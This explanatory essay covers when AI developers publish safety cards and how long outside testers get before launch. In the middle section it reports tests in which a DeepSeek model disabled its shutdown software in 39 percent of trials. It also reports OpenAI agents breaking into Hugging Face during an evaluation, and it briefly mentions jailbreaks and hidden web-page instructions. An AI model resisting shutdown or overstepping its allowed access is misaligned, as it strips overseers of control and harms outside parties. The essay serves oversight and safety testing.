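A business needs to know a model's faults before building on it, because switching later means engineers have to rewrite prompts and repeat their own tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for fuller system cards, describes how organisations rely on model cards to judge the risk of what they adopt, and find gaps in them. When documentation is delayed, these organisations have no card to use until it is published.

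The best model on the market also changes quickly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score, and GPT-4 led it for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. xAI took six weeks to publish the model card for Grok 4. With the same delay, a model that took the lead at release and held it for seven weeks would have a published card for only the last of those weeks.

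Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 16 April 2025, 22 days after the model's launch. In Epoch AI's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the highest-scoring reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) until OpenAI released o3 that same day. Anyone who chose Gemini 2.5 Pro while it led that ranking did so without a safety document.

The comparison with Epoch's index has limits. Grok 4 never led the index, since it tied with o3, which had come out twelve weeks earlier. People also keep using a model after a better one appears, and a card published in week six still helps everyone who adopts the model later. Customers who always move to the newest and strongest model lose the most from a delay.

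A new model can become widely used within days. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October 2026, and in the following week it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform where developers access and compare models, according to the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes Fangcun's tests of the model. When Fangcun warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when Fangcun told it to allow the shutdown. That finding is useful to anyone building an agent, but Fangcun had access only through the public interface, so it could not have tested the finished model before everyone else began using it.

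If a developer publishes its own results at launch, outsiders can check them from the first day. Stein-Perlman said that Grok 4's answer to a chemical-weapons request contradicted xAI's figure of zero, a comparison that was impossible until xAI published the figure.

A fixed date also makes it harder for a developer to drop an awkward report. Without one, a company that dislikes its results can wait until it has fixed the problem or until interest has moved to a newer model. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from ordinary slowness, because a late report might still be coming. There is no proof in the OpenAI, Google, xAI or Meta cases that a company held back a document because of its contents. But a document can easily go unpublished for innocent reasons, as when Google replaced Gemini 2.0 Pro before it considered a model card due. With a deadline, a missing report is at least a clear breach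 that someone can ask about.

### How often developers publish nothing

The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that the California research firm SemiAnalysis had reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The firm found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably came with statements too general to count.

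SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and counted only a figure or a substantive conclusion about a named model on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims by a company that it had trained or tested a model for safety. It also did not extend a flagship model's results to the model's other sizes and versions, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

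Counting each version of a model separately could lower the percentage a great deal. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough report on the largest scores one out of eight. The sample also combines 116 research models with 741 meant for products. The 3.6 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a major Chinese launch comes with safety results. The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. This finding is more informative because smaller versions cannot distort it.

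SemiAnalysis cautioned that a test may have been run even if no result was published. Some testing in China also takes place outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme in which companies register their models with CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute. CAICT planned to test the models in June and July and then publicise the results. A search of the companies' own documents could miss such results.

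SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, but theirs would probably also be well below 100 percent. Under the same rule, OpenAI's o3-pro would probably count as undocumented, because OpenAI referred its users to the card for o3. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a search for the cards of 14 widely used image and video generators, which found none for several of the most popular, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, though its grades cover much more than disclosure.

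According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly govern applications and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. Under these rules, at most 22 of the 857 Chinese releases had results published late, and more than 800 had none. This suggests that developers without a deadline may never publish, though it does not prove that a deadline would have produced the missing results.

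Customers do not seem to pressure developers to document their models either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compared the popularity of open-weight models with the depth of their documentation and found that popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Whether a model card mentioned safety depended more on who had made the model than on how popular it was.

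### The case against tying documents to releases

Companies release frontier models in a hurry, and a release is already complicated. If a model cannot go out until its safety document is ready, managers will press the safety staff to finish the document, and the staff will finish it on time whether or not it is any good. They may also have to drop more useful research to do so. Every duty that a law or pledge ties to launch day adds to this pressure.

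SpaceXAI published Grok 4.6's card on launch day and soon corrected several of its safety figures. But the card for Grok 4.5, which came six days after launch, also needed correcting, so the extra days did not prevent errors.

Publishing a document at launch also doesn't ensure that it covers safety well. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical subjects in more than 90 percent of them, while safety-critical subjects often appeared in fewer than half. In the study of open-weight models, many safety sections consisted of warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of any tests.

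A deeper objection is that much of the danger may come before the release. By the time the public gets a model, its developer has very likely been using it internally, and a thief could already have stolen it. If a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, it could first do harm on the company's own computers. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR reported that August. No customer was involved, and a document due at a public launch would have helped little.

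A rule based on releases could make this worse by encouraging staff to think an unreleased model is safe. It also doesn't cover models that the company never releases. That omission would become serious if private models pulled far ahead of public ones, for example by more than a year's progress at the 2025 pace, perhaps because AI systems were doing much of the research. The rule might even encourage companies to keep their models private, since it burdens only the ones they release.

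This is a good argument against relying on launch documents alone, but a weaker one for publishing them late. A release adds dangers, such as strangers trying jailbreaks or hiding instructions in web pages that a customer's agent reads. Customers can take precautions against these dangers if they know about them.

A company could instead report quarterly on all its important models, or publish a document within a fixed time after each release, such as a month. Quarterly reports would address the objections better, because no launch depends on them and they can include unreleased models. A company might have to report on a model clearly more capable than any it had released, once it had used the model internally for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, the requirement could apply only above a certain level of capability, and the company could wait a few months before publishing to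 avoid revealing its future products.

Under either schedule, people would use a new model while the latest report described an older one. That is tolerable if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company might train in the next six months. Google reasoned similarly when it used its tests of Gemini 2.0 to predict that the 2.5 models would stay below its critical levels. If progress sped up, the company would have to publish reports more often.

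Quarterly reports already look slow given how often the leading model has changed recently. A quarter is 13 weeks, almost twice the median time a model leads Epoch's index, so a model could take the lead and lose it again between two reports. A model released just after one report might go undocumented for about as long as GPT-4o, whose system card came 87 days after release. Even a one-month deadline would leave a typical leading model undocumented for more than half of its time in the lead.

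### A summary at launch and the full report later

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the document comes in two parts. On launch day, the developer would publish a summary of a page or two, listing the risk rating in each category before and after safeguards, the worst known weaknesses, and any unfinished tests. The full report would follow by a fixed date. Whoever approves a release should already have the information in the summary, so the developer would have little to write in a hurry.

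Parts of this rule already exist. California's law requires large developers to provide a risk summary by launch. The EU's code sometimes lets developers submit an interim report first and the complete one later, but those reports go to the regulator, not the public.

Meta came close to following such a rule with Muse Spark. It described some of its safety findings at launch, and its full report is dated 20 days later. So three weeks can be enough to produce more than 150 pages, at least when most of the tests are already complete. But Meta's launch post left out the "high risk" rating before safeguards, so a workable rule would have to say what the summary must contain. OpenAI's bare statement that deep research was medium risk would not be enough either.

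A company could still write a flattering summary, but the full report would expose it within weeks if the second deadline were firm. A summary may also contain honest mistakes, so developers would need to be able to correct it and publish a dated list of changes, as SpaceXAI did for Grok 4.6.

The rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally, which would still need something like the quarterly report. It also does not specify which releases it covers. OpenAI would presumably have said that GPT-4.1 needed neither document because it was not a frontier model.

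### Late publication and late testing

If a safety document is published after launch, customers start using the model without the information in it. Testing the model after launch is worse, because the results come too late to stop the release. Publishing the document at launch does not rule out late testing, since the document may describe only the tests finished by then.

Developers seldom say when they ran their own tests, but there is somewhat more information about outside testers. miclchen collected published statements about how long outsiders had access to a model before its release. The table shows some of these statements.

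| Model | Outside tester | Published testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days, ending 3 days before launch |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks, with first access four weeks before launch |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
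| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

Under the EU's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of severe risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 and, by METR's count, o3 and o4-mini had close to that much testing time. With three weeks or less, outsiders can find obvious weaknesses through basic prompting and red-teaming, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat a failed run.

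Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It decided not to give any formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Some developers allow more time. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records one whose longest period of continuous access was between three and five weeks. Longer testing may delay a release, which gives a company in a close race a reason to refuse it.

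Another argument for the two-part rule is that it leaves more time for testing. If the launch date is fixed and the complete document is due that day, writing it takes time away from testing. When the full report is due later, testers can work until the launch and write up the details afterwards.

Published dates show that METR had stopped testing o1-preview before OpenAI released it, and that red-teaming of GPT-4o continued after its launch. But miclchen warns that testers given access a week before launch may not have worked for the whole week, and that the version they tested may differ from the public one. Accounts of the same work can also differ. For o3, OpenAI reports 15 days and METR reports three weeks, which match only if OpenAI was counting working days.

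The record has the least data on the companies whose timing was most in dispute. It includes only models with a published testing time, which leaves one Google model, from early 2024, and none from xAI or Meta, so it has no data on how long outsiders tested Grok 4 or Muse Spark before launch. miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the entries, so particular figures are safer to take from the original documents.

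Developers could fix much of this by publishing the test date and model version with each result. That would have shown whether xAI tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before or after the critics complained.

Readers would still have to trust the dates. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that the public is at the mercy of "a private company grading its own homework", and that the same companies decide what to release and when. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require transparency reports from every developer it covers and a yearly independent compliance audit of the larger ones, according to Hashim in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. If those auditors could see a company's internal test records, they could establish what the company had finished by launch day, even if the public report came out weeks later.
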